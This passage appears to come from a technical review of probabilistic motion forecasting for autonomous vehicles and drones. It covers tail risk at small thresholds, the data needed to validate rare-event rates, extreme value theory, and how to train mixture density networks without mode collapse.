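For δ of about 0.01 and above, the count roughly matched the Gaussian. Below that the two diverged, and Cheng and colleagues report that the models they tested were often off by several orders of magnitude on rare events. Mixtures of two, three and four Gaussians did no better at low δ. The *noisy rational* model, which assumes a driver usually picks the best action and picks worse ones with exponentially lower probability, would not do better either, because in this setting it reduces to the same Gaussian.

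Small thresholds also made the regions too large to plan around. A region of five standard deviations (a δ of roughly 10⁻⁷) extended into the neighbouring lanes because a few drivers had swerved unexpectedly. A planner that avoided this region would have difficulty driving alongside another car.

This is strong evidence against trusting a simple Gaussian below 0.01 on those roads, but it comes from one dataset, and four components are few for a mixture. The researchers also fitted distributions directly instead of training a network. They argue that a network with a Gaussian output can only do worse than the best-fitting Gaussian. That is true if both have the same information, but a network with more detailed inputs might distinguish scenes that the experiment pooled and give each its own spread.

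*SAIL* (2026) reports that learned predictors get significantly worse in rare, safety-critical scenes. Real predictors face this difficulty, which the matched scenes removed. *SAIL* also reports that researchers have no agreed definition of such rare scenes, and that many identify them by the errors of one particular model, which makes results hard to compare.

### How much data a small δ needs

*Quantile regression* avoids assuming a distribution by looking for the smallest tube that contains a share 1 − δ of the training trajectories. On the motorway data it was much more accurate than the Gaussian for δ above 0.1, but its accuracy fell quickly as δ decreased. At δ = 10⁻⁶, only one of a million trajectories would fall outside the tube, which is little evidence for where the edge belongs.

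Cheng and colleagues then varied the size of the training set and recorded the smallest δ at which the tube was still accurate to within a fixed factor. Ten times more data allowed a δ about ten times smaller. If this trend continued, a δ of 10⁻⁸ would require trillions of kilometres of driving. All the cars and trucks in the United States drove about five trillion kilometres in 2018. A related method, scenario optimisation, reached a δ of only about 10⁻⁴ with 40,000 trajectories from matching scenes. The number of past cases needed for conformal prediction also grows as 1/δ.

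A theorem from learning theory led them to conclude that no other method would scale better. Drawing a region is a classification problem, in which each trajectory falls inside or outside, and the number of examples $N$ needed to keep the error probability below δ is

$$N=\Omega\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}+\frac{\mathrm{VCdim}(M)}{\delta}\right).$$

The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least some constant times". The VC dimension of a model $M$ is the largest number of points that the model can split into inside and outside in every possible way, so more flexible regions have a higher VC dimension. At δ = 10⁻⁸ the logarithm is 18.4, and the second term dominates once the VC dimension exceeds 18.4. The requirement is then proportional to 1/δ, as in the measurements.

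Their synthetic test shows when this conclusion does not hold. They fitted Gaussians to 10,000 artificial points from each of three known distributions and checked the fits on ten million new points. When the points came from a Gaussian, the fit was accurate at low δ too. When they added uniform noise, the fit greatly overestimated the number of violations, and when they added non-uniform noise, violations were about ten times more common than the fit predicted. More training points did not help.

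Quantile bounds learned from a million Gaussian points, by contrast, were accurate only down to probabilities of about 0.001. The theorem applies to methods that must work for any distribution, and a method that assumes the correct formula needs far less data. But only data from the tail, which is scarce, can confirm that the formula is correct there.

### What a test without failures proves

Checking a finished region takes less data than learning one. If the true probability of a violation is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $N$ independent trials is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives $p\approx3/N$, because $\ln 0.05\approx-3$. So if no violation occurs in $N$ trials, its probability is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence, a result known as the *rule of three*.

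To support δ = 10⁻⁸, a test therefore needs 300 million ten-second horizons without a violation. That is 830,000 hours, or 83 million kilometres at 100 km/h. This is far less than trillions of kilometres because the test checks one overall rate for a region that is already fixed. Finding where the region's edge should lie in each kind of scene requires many examples near and beyond it. The highD dataset covers about 110,000 vehicles, so with one independent horizon per vehicle and no violations, it could support no δ smaller than 2.7 × 10⁻⁵.

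Betschinske and colleagues find the same calculation in ISO 21448, which requires a test distance of $-\ln(\alpha)/A$ without a hazardous event. Here $A$ is the highest acceptable rate of such events, and $\alpha$ is the accepted chance that a system with a higher rate passes by luck. The formula assumes a constant rate and independent events, and the test routes must represent real use. If one event occurs, the system fails the test. The engineers cannot then keep driving until the average looks better, because that would give a bad system extra chances to pass.

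### A repeat with trained networks

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, made a similar comparison with a trained network. Their LSTM reads 2.4 seconds of motion and outputs the mean and standard deviation of a vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead. They applied it to highD, to other drone recordings from the United States and China, and to recordings of automated vehicles. Errors beyond five predicted standard deviations were, on average, about 71,000 times as common as a Gaussian predicts. The Laplace and Student's t distributions, which have heavier tails, still underestimated how common these errors were by factors of 3.5 to 27.

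The wrong shape cannot explain all of this gap. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most 4% of *any* distribution lies more than five standard deviations from its mean. But for one set of recordings of cars with adaptive cruise control, the curve that Chen and colleagues fitted implies that about 21% of the errors lie more than five predicted standard deviations out. The network's predicted standard deviations must have been much too small, so the ratio reflects errors in both width and shape. The study supports the practical warning from 2021 that the tail of a Gaussian forecast can be badly wrong, but it does not show that the assumed formula alone is the cause.

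They also simulated traffic with each model. With Gaussian noise, human-driven cars had no crashes in 35.3 million miles. By the rule of three, that puts the simulated crash rate below 8.5 × 10⁻⁸ per mile, compared with a real rate of about 2 × 10⁻⁶. With their own heavy-tailed distribution, the rate was 3.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is statistically compatible with the real one. This agreement is encouraging, but a correct overall rate does not show that the model gives the right risk in any particular scene. The forecasts are also very short. On highD, the error distributions looked similar up to 0.8 seconds ahead, but a planner needs forecasts several seconds ahead.

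### Extrapolating from near misses

*Extreme value theory* is a branch of statistics for estimating events rarer than any in the data. One common method keeps only the values beyond a high threshold $u$ and fits a *generalised Pareto* distribution to the amounts by which they exceed it:

$$P(X>u+y\mid X>u)=\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{s}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $s$ sets the typical size of an excess. The shape $\xi$ sets how quickly the tail thins out. A positive value gives a heavy tail, zero gives an exponential tail, and a negative value gives a tail that ends at a fixed point. In road safety, $X$ is often the time to collision with its sign reversed. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) fits the curve to near misses and uses it to estimate the probability that the time to collision reaches zero, which requires no crash records.

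Betschinske and colleagues describe how Åsljung and others used the method to predict collision rates from far less driving than a failure-free test would need. The predicted rates were consistent with traffic statistics, but they depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness to a collision.

An example shows how sensitive the extrapolation is. Suppose a car strays more than 1 m sideways once in 1,000 horizons, the scale is 0.25 m, and a collision requires straying 3 m.

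| Shape ξ | Estimated collision probability |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.2 | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |

Fitting $\xi$ to 100 excesses gives a standard error of about 0.1, which is too large to distinguish these rows reliably. The estimates above and below 10⁻⁸ would all be plausible.

Chen and colleagues propose applying a generalised Pareto distribution to the size of every error, not only the largest. With their average shape for human drivers and the scale they hold fixed, the δ = 10⁻⁸ limit is about 234 standard deviations, compared with 5.7 for a Gaussian. If the standard deviation is 0.1 m/s², that is an acceleration of 23 m/s², more than twice what ordinary tyres can deliver. A distribution that fits the available data well can therefore still give physically impossible values beyond the range of those data.

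Extreme value theory also cannot reveal a manoeuvre that is absent from the data. If all the recorded excesses come from ordinary wobble within a lane, the fitted tail describes larger wobbles, not a rare cut-in like the one in example B. These methods also do not usually produce a forecast for a planner. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) reviews work by Anis and others that estimated crash risk on main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles from the perception data of automated vehicles. The review notes that their output is a statistical estimate, not a constraint that a controller can use.

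### Relying on other parts of the system

No single part of a car has to reach 10⁻⁸ alone if its backups fail independently. Two independent sensors that each miss an obstacle once in 10,000 times will both miss it once in a hundred million. Cheng and colleagues accept this for sensors, which can fail for different reasons, but consider independence an unfair assumption for predicting human behaviour. If a driver does something that hardly ever occurs in recorded traffic, two predictors are likely to be wrong at once. If each predictor fails once in 10,000 times and only a tenth of those failures are common to both, the joint failure rate is about 10⁻⁵, a thousand times higher than if they were independent. According to Betschinske and colleagues, ISO 21448 likewise allows credit for redundancy only where an analysis has ruled out shared causes of failure or included them in the statistics.

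Emergency braking is a better candidate for an independent layer, because it can react to what the other car is doing now without a long forecast. But to make up for a forecast that is wrong a thousand times more often than is acceptable, it would have to prevent 99.9% of the resulting collisions. Waymo estimates that existing automatic emergency braking prevents about 50% of crashes in which a car strikes the one in front, which are about a quarter of all crashes. A driverless car with sensors on every side may do better, but it still needs room to stop, and a car that cuts in at close range leaves very little.

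Cheng and colleagues prefer to add rules that other agents must obey. They would also write these as assume-guarantee contracts, this time between road users. For example, a driver may not pretend to yield to a merging car and then speed up to hit it, provided that others do not mislead that driver either. Learned models would predict the usual behaviour, and the contracts would rule out the most dangerous departures from it, so the planner would no longer need a probability for those departures.

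But people break rules. If one driver in 100,000 violates the contract and the machine has no other protection, no one can guarantee a collision probability below that level, however well the machine predicts everyone else. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they are trading one challenge for another. The trade has an advantage, because an engineer can read a contract and argue about whether it is reasonable, which is hardly possible with the far tail of a probability density.

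*Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) gives some support to the idea of adding prior knowledge. It combines three existing networks with guidance from explicit symbolic knowledge. The average error hardly changed in the easier 60 to 70% of scenes, but in the hardest tenth the improvement was 9 to 19 times the average improvement across all scenes. The error measures distance from the true path, so the result does not show whether the probabilities of rare movements improved.

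### What a driverless fleet's record adds

Waymo reports that its driverless cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Over 271.3 million miles through June 2026, they had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with a human benchmark of 3.77, and 0.01 crashes with serious injury or death per million miles, compared with 0.21. At 30 mph, 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ injury crashes per ten-second prediction horizon.

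The company compiled the comparison itself, but from crash reports that it must file with the American road safety regulator, and other researchers can download the data. It adjusted the benchmark to account for the areas where its cars drive and, for injury crashes, for human crashes not reported to the police. The record covers surface streets but not motorways, and it contains too few miles for a result on fatal crashes. Even with no fatal crashes, 271.3 million miles would only put an upper bound of 1.1 per 100 million miles on the rate.

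These figures reflect the complete service: sensors, forecasts, planner, brakes, the choice of streets, human agents who give the car information remotely when it is unsure, and the reactions of other drivers. A forecast with a badly wrong tail can go unnoticed if the planner keeps a generous distance or the other driver brakes. Even an accurate forecast cannot prevent every crash, since another car may hit one that is standing still. An engineer cannot test the forecast itself from crash counts and mileage, because that requires the probabilities the predictor gave before each event and a record of all the occasions when it gave similar probabilities and nothing happened.

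## Choosing a family and training a mixture to keep its modes

A designer can replace the single Gaussian with another family by changing only the network's last layer and loss. Other families have heavier tails, hard limits or more than one peak, and each corrects part of the Gaussian's misfit. Training is the harder part, because a network that could output several modes often ends up with only one or a few, a failure called *mode collapse*.

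### Families with a single peak

With a Gaussian, the network outputs five numbers for a position on the ground, namely two means, two standard deviations and a correlation. *Rules of the Road* (Hong, Sapp and Philbin, 2019) has the network output the logarithm of each standard deviation, which can vary over a wider range without numerical problems. This changes how the network trains, but the distribution's tails stay Gaussian.

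The *Laplace* distribution replaces the squared error with the absolute error:

$$p(y)=\frac{1}{2b}\exp\left(-\frac{|y-\mu|}{b}\right),\qquad -\log p(y)=\log 2b+\frac{|y-\mu|}{b}.$$

For a Laplace distribution, the network outputs a centre $\mu$ and a scale $b$ for each axis. The average loss is lowest when $\mu$ is the median of the true distribution and $b$ is the mean absolute distance from that median, so a few extreme recordings shift the fit less than they would shift a Gaussian fit.

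In the earlier mix of easy and difficult scenes, the sideways deviation has a standard deviation of 0.3 m in 94% of cases and 1.5 m in the rest. The fitted Laplace has $b=0.30$ m and gives a probability of 0.011% for a deviation of more than 2.5 m to one side. The true probability is 0.29%, so the Laplace underestimates it by a factor of 26, compared with 60,000 for the Gaussian. The Laplace helps less in example B, where the car rarely cuts in, because the missing probability is in a second peak. It gives a probability of 0.0008% for a shift of more than 3 m, but the true probability is 0.95%.

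In two dimensions, designers often multiply one Laplace distribution per axis, which makes the density depend on the orientation of the axes. With $b=0.3$ m, the density 3 m from the centre is 63 times lower along the diagonal than along an axis. The axes should therefore follow the agent's heading rather than compass directions.

In *Collaborative Uncertainty in Multi-Agent Trajectory Forecasting*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2021) trained two existing predictors with both losses on the road datasets Argoverse and nuScenes. The Laplace loss reduced the final position error in all eight comparisons, by 3 to 25 cm on errors of 3 to 11 m. These errors measure only the distance from the predicted centre to the true position, so they do not test the tails of the predicted distribution.

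Tang and colleagues also let the covariance include correlations between agents. On synthetic Gaussian tracks of three agents with correlated motions, this reduced the KL divergence between the predicted and true distributions from 6.68 to 0.40. A well-chosen distribution for each agent is therefore not enough if the designer wrongly assumes that the agents move independently. Tang and colleagues' joint Laplace model has a weakness for risk calculations, however, because its tails within any one scene are Gaussian rather than Laplace. To avoid an intractable function in the density, they have the network output an extra scale for each scene, which makes the density a Gaussian with a rescaled covariance.

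*Student's t* distribution has heavier tails still:

$$p(y)=\frac{\Gamma\left(\frac{\nu+1}{2}\right)}{\Gamma\left(\frac{\nu}{2}\right)\sqrt{\pi\nu}\,s}\left(1+\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{\nu s^2}\right)^{-(\nu+1)/2}.$$

The network outputs a centre $\mu$, a scale $s$ and the *degrees of freedom* $\nu$. The gamma functions $\Gamma$ only make the total probability equal one. The tails are heavy when $\nu$ is small, and the distribution approaches a Gaussian as $\nu$ grows. Averaging Gaussians that share a centre but differ in width can produce exactly this distribution, so it suits a hidden mix of easy and difficult scenes. With $\nu=3$ and the same variance as the mix above, it gives a 0.13% probability of a deviation beyond 2.5 m, a little under half the true probability.

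The choice between these families matters more as the risk threshold gets smaller. The table gives the one-sided margin in standard deviations when all three have the same mean and variance.

| Risk threshold δ | Gaussian | Laplace | Student's t, ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.001 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| 0.00000001 | 5.6 | 12.5 | 277 |

For a standard deviation of 0.3 m, the last row gives a margin of 1.7 m, 3.8 m or 83 m, depending on the distribution. The Gaussian margin of 1.7 m may be far too small, and the Student's t margin of 83 m would stop any planner from moving.

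A *truncated Gaussian* cuts the density off at a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ and rescales what remains:

$$p(y)=\frac{\varphi\left(\frac{y-\mu}{\sigma}\right)}{\sigma\left[\Phi\left(\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma}\right)-\Phi\left(\frac{l-\mu}{\sigma}\right)\right]}\quad\text{for } l\le y\le u,$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard bell curve. The network outputs $\mu$ and $\sigma$, and the designer takes the limits from walls or from the agent's top speed and acceleration. As $\sigma$ grows, the density between the limits flattens, so this family can match the cyclist who is equally likely to be anywhere between two walls. Training is fragile, however. A single recorded position outside the limits has a density of zero and an infinite loss, so the limits must also leave room for tracking errors.

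*PhysVarMix* (Li and Westerlund, 2025) instead applies limits after the forecast. It moves any predicted point that is too far away, or more than 45 degrees off the current heading, to the edge of the permitted sector. A planner that treats these points as samples will overestimate the probability along that edge.

### What a mixture adds

None of the families above can represent a cyclist who passes on one side or the other. A Gaussian mixture can:

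$$p(\mathbf{y}\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(x)\,\mathcal{N}\big(\mathbf{y};\boldsymbol\mu_k(x),\Sigma_k(x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is everything the network has observed, $\mathcal{N}$ is the Gaussian density, and the weights $\pi_k$ are positive and sum to one. Bishop called a network with this output a *mixture density network*. In two dimensions, it outputs six numbers per component and time step: a weight and the five parameters of a two-dimensional Gaussian. The components can also be Laplace, Student's t or truncated Gaussian distributions, and hybrid probabilistic zonotopes combine Gaussian spreads with bounded regions.

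| Family | Network outputs, per axis | Misfit it repairs | Misfit it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | centre, width | none | several peaks, heavy tails, limits |
| Laplace | centre, scale | moderately heavy tails | several peaks, limits |
| Student's t | centre, scale, degrees of freedom | heavy tails | several peaks, limits |
| Truncated Gaussian | centre, width | limits known in advance | several peaks, movements beyond a wrong limit |
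| Gaussian mixture | centre and width per component, plus shared weights | several peaks, skew, curved spreads | far tails, modes too rare to learn |

With enough components, a mixture can approximate almost any smooth density. In principle, the designer could place many narrow Gaussians wherever the agent might be, like the bars of a histogram, and weight each by the probability that the agent is near it. A row of them could follow the arc of possible positions for the drone whose heading was uncertain.

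This guarantee concerns the total difference between the two densities, to which a manoeuvre with a probability of 1 in 10,000 contributes almost nothing. A mixture can therefore be a very close approximation and still omit the manoeuvre. Far from the centre, the density of any finite Gaussian mixture also falls off as fast as that of its widest component. Two components with the same centre and different widths reproduce the mix of easy and difficult scenes exactly, but they don't help with a third, even less predictable kind of scene. This fits the motorway experiment of Cheng and colleagues, where extra components did not help at low δ.

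The guarantee also does not mean that training will find the right components. Chen, Bayrooti and Morad (2026), in *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization*, report that mixture networks converge slowly and often use one component to cover several modes.

### How components merge, die or shrink

Training handles each recorded scene in the same way. The network reads the agent's past and outputs raw numbers. A *softmax* turns $K$ of them, $z_1$ to $z_K$, into weights $\pi_k=e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, and an exponential keeps each standard deviation positive. The software then computes the log density of the recorded position under each component and adds the log of that component's weight. Combining the results gives the loss:

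$$L=-\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{y};\boldsymbol\mu_k,\Sigma_k).$$

*Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025), a textbook, warns that this sum can underflow. For example, if every log density is −800, a computer rounds each exponential to zero, and the logarithm of zero is infinite. The *log-sum-exp* method avoids this by subtracting the largest log term before exponentiating and adding it back at the end. According to *Multimodal Scientific Learning Beyond Diffusions and Flows* (2026), stable training depends on this method, especially when the weights are very unequal or the spreads are small.

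The derivatives of the loss explain most of what goes wrong. Define the *responsibility* of component $k$ for a recording as its share of the predicted density there:

$$r_k=\frac{\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{y};\boldsymbol\mu_k,\Sigma_k)}{\sum_j\pi_j\,\mathcal{N}(\mathbf{y};\boldsymbol\mu_j,\Sigma_j)}.$$

In one dimension,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial\mu_k}=-r_k\,\frac{y-\mu_k}{\sigma_k^2},\qquad\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}=\pi_k-r_k.$$

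Each component therefore moves toward the recorded position in proportion to its responsibility, and its weight rises or falls toward its responsibility.

Components *merge* when they share responsibility for all the recordings. Suppose that in example A, where the cyclist passes 2 m to the left or right, two components start near the centre line with wide spreads. Each is about half responsible for every recording, so the pulls to the left and right cancel. Moving one component half a metre left and the other half a metre right, with the widths adjusted to keep the overall variance the same, lowers the average loss by less than 0.001. The loss is almost flat near the merged state, even though two components in the right places would lower it by 1.22.

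Hong and colleagues add that two equally weighted Gaussians of the same width form a single peak if their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart. Gaussians centred on two lanes 3.5 m apart therefore merge into one peak once their standard deviation reaches 1.75 m. A single peak is correct if drivers' positions really vary that much. But training can also end with a single peak when the real paths are distinct, because no term in the loss directly pushes the components apart.

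A component *dies* when it is so far from the data that it has almost no responsibility. Suppose two components have equal weights and standard deviations of 1 m, with one at the recorded position and the other 6 m away. The distant one has a responsibility of about 15 in a billion, so training hardly moves it but quickly lowers its weight from a half toward zero.

Finally, a component can shrink onto a single recorded position while the others cover the rest of the data. In two dimensions, each tenfold reduction in both of its standard deviations raises the log density at that position by 4.6. The training loss therefore has no lower limit, and it keeps falling as forecasts for new scenes get worse.

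### Ways to keep components apart

Some remedies keep the mixture loss and restrict what the network can output. *Estimating Spectrum-Free Information Bounds for Generative Surrogates Beyond Conditional Collapse* (2026) describes a current recipe for an eight-component network in another field. It sets a lower limit on the spread so that components cannot shrink onto single points. To stabilise the early steps, it applies a temperature to the raw mixture weights on a schedule over the first half of training. It also adds a penalty that compares the average squared error with the predicted variance. This penalty detects wrong widths but not wrong shapes, so the single Gaussian fitted to the cyclist who passes left or right satisfies it exactly.

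Chen, Bayrooti and Morad change the size of the training steps. Their method divides each component's step by its weight and corrects for its width, so the mean moves in proportion to

$$\frac{r_k}{\pi_k}(y-\mu_k).$$

Dividing by a weight of 0.01 makes up for the component being responsible for only one recording in a hundred. In a test with two Gaussians, the ordinary loss left one component covering both, while the new method separated them. Training converged up to ten times faster with almost no extra computation. However, $r_k/\pi_k$ is still close to zero for a component far from all the data, so the correction does little to move it. A rare component that does move will still depend on very few recordings.

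*Winner-takes-all* training removes the pull toward the average. The network outputs $K$ candidate positions $\mathbf{h}_k$, and only the one nearest to the recorded position receives a training signal:

$$L=\min_k\lVert\mathbf{h}_k-\mathbf{y}\rVert.$$

A recording of a cyclist passing on the left then moves only one candidate to the left. The result depends heavily on where the candidates start. A candidate that never wins stays where it is, and one that wins for two groups of recordings settles between them. A relaxed version also gives each losing candidate a small share of the training signal, but this draws the losers to the middle of all the outcomes and creates a false mode there.

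Makansi, Ilg and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks*, proposed *evolving winner-takes-all*. Training at first moves every candidate toward the recorded position, then only the nearest few, and finally only the nearest one. As the number of winners falls, candidates stuck between two groups can move to one of them.

If several correct answers are available for the same scene, training can match each one to a different output. *Deep-PANTHER* (Tordesillas and How, 2023) does this for a drone that plans its own path around an obstacle. A slow optimiser supplied several good paths per scene, and matching them one-to-one with the network's outputs reduced the squared error by a factor of up to 18 compared with winner-takes-all methods. This can't be done directly with recorded traffic because it contains only one future per scene.

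Designers can also tie each component to a particular kind of path. Before training, they group the recorded paths into a few typical ones, called *anchors*. The network outputs a probability for each anchor, a correction to its path and a spread, and each recording trains the component whose anchor is nearest. Because this assignment does not depend on the network's output, the components cannot all converge on the same path. But a movement unlike every anchor needs a large correction. *Learned queries* replace the fixed paths with vectors, one per component. The network learns these vectors during training and combines them with the scene. They adapt better to unusual junctions, but if winner-takes-all decides which query to train, some may again never be chosen.

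Hong and colleagues similarly used a hidden variable with one value per component. Each value always selects the same function of the scene, which stops the components from swapping roles. None of these methods guarantees distinct forecasts. Li and Westerlund note that earlier predictors, including the anchor-based MultiPath, often have collapsed modes or redundant paths. Their own method draws many sample paths and keeps only those whose endpoints are at least a set distance apart. This filter removes duplicates after training but cannot add a manoeuvre that the samples lack. A planner also has to add the probability of each discarded path to that of a similar remaining path, or the computed risk will be too low.

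Staged training fits the means before the spreads. Makansi and colleagues trained their standard mixture network for 150,000 steps on the means alone, then for 50,000 steps with the spreads added, and finally on the full mixture loss. To stabilise training, they also set an upper limit on the spread and raised it gradually.

### What winner-takes-all does to the probabilities

The basic winner-takes-all loss does not include probabilities for the candidates, and their positions are a poor guide to how likely each one is. In example B, the neighbouring car cuts in 1% of the time. With two candidates and a loss based on squared distance, the loss is lowest when there is one candidate in each lane. A planner that treats the two as equally likely then puts the probability of a cut-in at 50%, which is fifty times the true value.

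With plain distance, which Makansi and colleagues used, the best solution puts both candidates in the car's own lane. The average distance is then 0.17 m, compared with 0.24 m for one candidate in each lane, because a slightly better fit to 99% of the recordings outweighs a large error in the remaining 1%. Winner-takes-all can therefore also drop a rare mode. With enough candidates, one covers the cut-in, but the designer cannot tell from $K$ alone whether this has happened.

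A common solution is to output a weight for each candidate and add the loss $-\log\pi_{\text{winner}}$. This loss is lowest when each weight equals how often its candidate wins, so the weights are proper probabilities. If three candidates share a lane, they split its probability, so a planner has to add their weights to get the lane's probability.

The spreads also need correcting. Suppose the true distribution is a single Gaussian and two candidates each cover one half of it. If each candidate learns its standard deviation only from the recordings assigned to it, the result is 0.60 of the true value. The mixture of the two has the right overall variance, but it underestimates the probability of deviations beyond three true standard deviations by a factor of about 20. Further training on the full mixture loss can correct both the weights and the spreads, but it may bring back the merging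 that winner-takes-all was meant to prevent.

### An early test with known distributions

Makansi and colleagues combined these steps in 2019. They trained the first stage of their network with evolving winner-takes-all to output 20 or 40 candidates. The second stage assigns these candidates to four mixture components. A component's weight is the share of candidates assigned to it, and its variance includes the candidates' own spreads and the distances between them. Finally, they trained both stages together on the mixture loss.

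Measuring the error in a whole distribution requires knowing the true one, so the researchers simulated a car and a pedestrian at a crossing, both moving by random rules they had written. For instance, the pedestrian waited at the corner while the car crossed, and the car could leave by any of three exits. They scored the predictions by the *earth mover's distance*, which is the smallest total of probability moved times distance moved that turns the predicted distribution into the true one. They also had the networks forecast five seconds ahead on the Stanford Drone Dataset, which contains overhead footage of real people and vehicles on a campus. Each scene there has only one recorded outcome, so they could compute only the NLL. Lower is better in every column.

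| Output | Earth mover's distance, simulated | NLL, simulated | NLL, Stanford Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peak | 2.43 | 26.13 | 9.88 |
| Grid of probabilities | 2.36 | 9.73 | 9.35 |
| Standard mixture network | 1.83 | 9.20 | 9.71 |
| Two-stage mixture | 1.57 | 8.33 | 9.33 |

The simulated results are good evidence that several modes help and that the two-stage method keeps more of them. The standard mixture network was also trained in stages, yet it still collapsed often. On the real data, the two-stage method clearly beat the standard mixture but led the grid by only 0.02. Its modes were also further apart than the standard mixture's, although this does not prove that they were in the right places.

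Makansi and colleagues also compared the candidates before the second stage. Plain winner-takes-all had the smallest error for its best candidate, 6.96 compared with 9.84 for the evolving version, but its earth mover's distance was about twice as large, 3.94 compared with 1.89. A benchmark that scores only the best candidate would have ranked the method with the worse distribution higher.

The mixture networks' published failures involve cases that are rare in the data, which any mixture would have trouble predicting. In one scene, both networks missed a right turn that was very rare in the training data. In another, they predicted a car's motion poorly, and the campus recordings seldom include cars.

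### Which car goes first

A predictor can output five different paths and still omit the possibility that matters to a planner, which at a junction is often a particular order in which two cars pass. *Mode Collapse Happens* (Hugenholtz, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, measured how often predictions omit such an order.

The method uses pairs of vehicles that start on separate paths and later share one, as when merging or crossing. The line between the two vehicles rotates clockwise if one goes first and anticlockwise if the other does. At each moment, software checks which orders are still possible by simulating one vehicle speeding up and the other slowing down within comfortable limits, and then the reverse. Hugenholtz counts mode collapse whenever an order is possible but appears in none of the predictions.

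Only 351 of the 16,756 pairs of vehicles recorded together in the nuScenes data were such encounters, and 41 of these were in the test set. Hugenholtz compared AgentFormer, a neural network that outputs five joint predictions for all the vehicles, with a rule that each car keeps its current speed and heading. The reference was an "oracle" that was given the true paths but not the speeds.

| Six-second forecasts | Most likely prediction has the right order | Some prediction has the right order | A possible order is missing |
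|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer | 74% | 89% | 70% |
| Constant speed and heading | 81% | 81% | 100% |
| Oracle | 86% | 100% | 19% |

The 70% figure overstates the danger, because many of the missing orders were possible but very unlikely given the cars' speeds. Hugenholtz acknowledges that the measure ignores both likelihood and consequences. It is more worrying that at 11% of moments, none of the five predictions had the order that actually occurred. For two of the 41 pairs, this was still true at the last moment when both orders were possible. The simple rule also beat AgentFormer's most likely prediction, so the network predicted more modes but was no better at picking the most likely one.

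Hugenholtz attributes the oracle's 19% to the number of combinations, which doubles with every additional pair. But the measure only requires both orders of each pair to appear somewhere among the predictions. A ranking of all the vehicles and its reverse contain both orders of every pair, so two well-chosen predictions could be enough if neither leads to a collision. The oracle kept the five combinations with the highest average speed, which may be why some of the orders were missing.

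A fourth model in the test, Categorical Traffic Transformer, is designed with separate modes for lanes and for the order of passing. The published version produced identical predictions for every mode, but Hugenholtz could not reproduce the model's original results, so this failure is weak evidence about the design.

In the later paper of the same name, Hugenholtz, Meszaros and colleagues (2025) also conclude that predictors sometimes miss the right passing order until just before it becomes inevitable. They also report that AgentFormer's coverage of passing orders differs by almost 50% between nuScenes and Waymo's dataset, so a rate from one dataset does not carry over to another. In 2026, Chen, Bayrooti and Morad still describe collapse as an obstacle to using mixture networks, and recent designs continue to add floors, penalties and filters against it.

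### A mixture for drones

Roads limit where a car can go, and designers can use lanes as anchors, but drones, birds and windblown debris have no lanes. *AeroCast* forecasts the motion of such obstacles five seconds ahead from two seconds of positions and velocities. It produces five-Gaussian mixtures with a transformer, which compares all the observed time steps with one another directly.

Its designers, Ullah and Baca, found that the mixture loss alone can spread all the components over the data with none close to the true path. They therefore add a small squared-error term for the component with the largest weight. This gives the planner a more accurate main path, but when an obstacle is equally likely to turn left or right, the squared error pulls that component toward the average of the two turns.

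Their data consist of 90,116 short sequences, 57% from real indoor flights of a 27-gram quadcopter and the rest synthetic. On the 13,500 held-out sequences, the average position error was 5.5 cm, half that of the best of four other networks with the same mixture output. Each forecast took 0.1 milliseconds. For random flight, the error after five seconds rose to 39 cm, compared with 54 cm for the best alternative. The best of five sampled paths had an error of 5.2 cm, barely below the main path's 5.5 cm, which suggests that most of these flights had only one likely continuation. These flights are therefore a weak test of whether the mixture keeps several modes.

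The network's predicted spreads are not yet accurate enough for a collision calculation. The calibration error was 0.647, where 0 is perfect. This error is the average gap between the predicted and observed shares of outcomes within a given number of standard deviations. If the intervals are evenly spaced, spreads that are too wide could produce an error of at most about 0.24, which means that far fewer outcomes fell inside the intervals than the network predicted.

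The reported NLL of −13.28 per step also conflicts with the 5 cm floor on the standard deviation. With that floor, the NLL of a three-dimensional mixture cannot fall below −6.2 for positions in metres, or −9.0 in the network's scaled units. Either the floor did not work as described or the published scores use another scale. An engineer should measure the network's coverage directly before relying on its predicted spreads.

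### How many components to use

Ullah and Baca also varied the number of components and kept everything else the same.

| Components | Average position error | NLL | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 cm | −12.38 | 0.654 |
| 3 | 7.6 cm | −12.81 | 0.641 |
| 5 | 5.5 cm | −13.29 | 0.647 |
| 10 | 10.1 cm | −14.02 | 0.667 |

In the table, five components gave the lowest main-path error, ten the best likelihood and three the best calibration. The best number of components therefore depends on whether a planner follows only the main path or adds up risk over the whole distribution. Main-path error is a poor guide to collision risk because it ignores every component except the one with the largest weight.

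The number of manoeuvres is a better starting point for choosing the number of components, $K$. A car at a crossroads may turn left, turn right, go straight on or stop, so the mixture needs at least four components. If some drivers follow each path closely and others stray widely, giving each manoeuvre a narrow and a wide component brings the total to eight. Beyond that, extra components mostly duplicate existing ones. For joint forecasts of several vehicles, the number of manoeuvre combinations soon exceeds any practical $K$, so the designer has to decide which pairs can come into conflict with the machine and cover those first.

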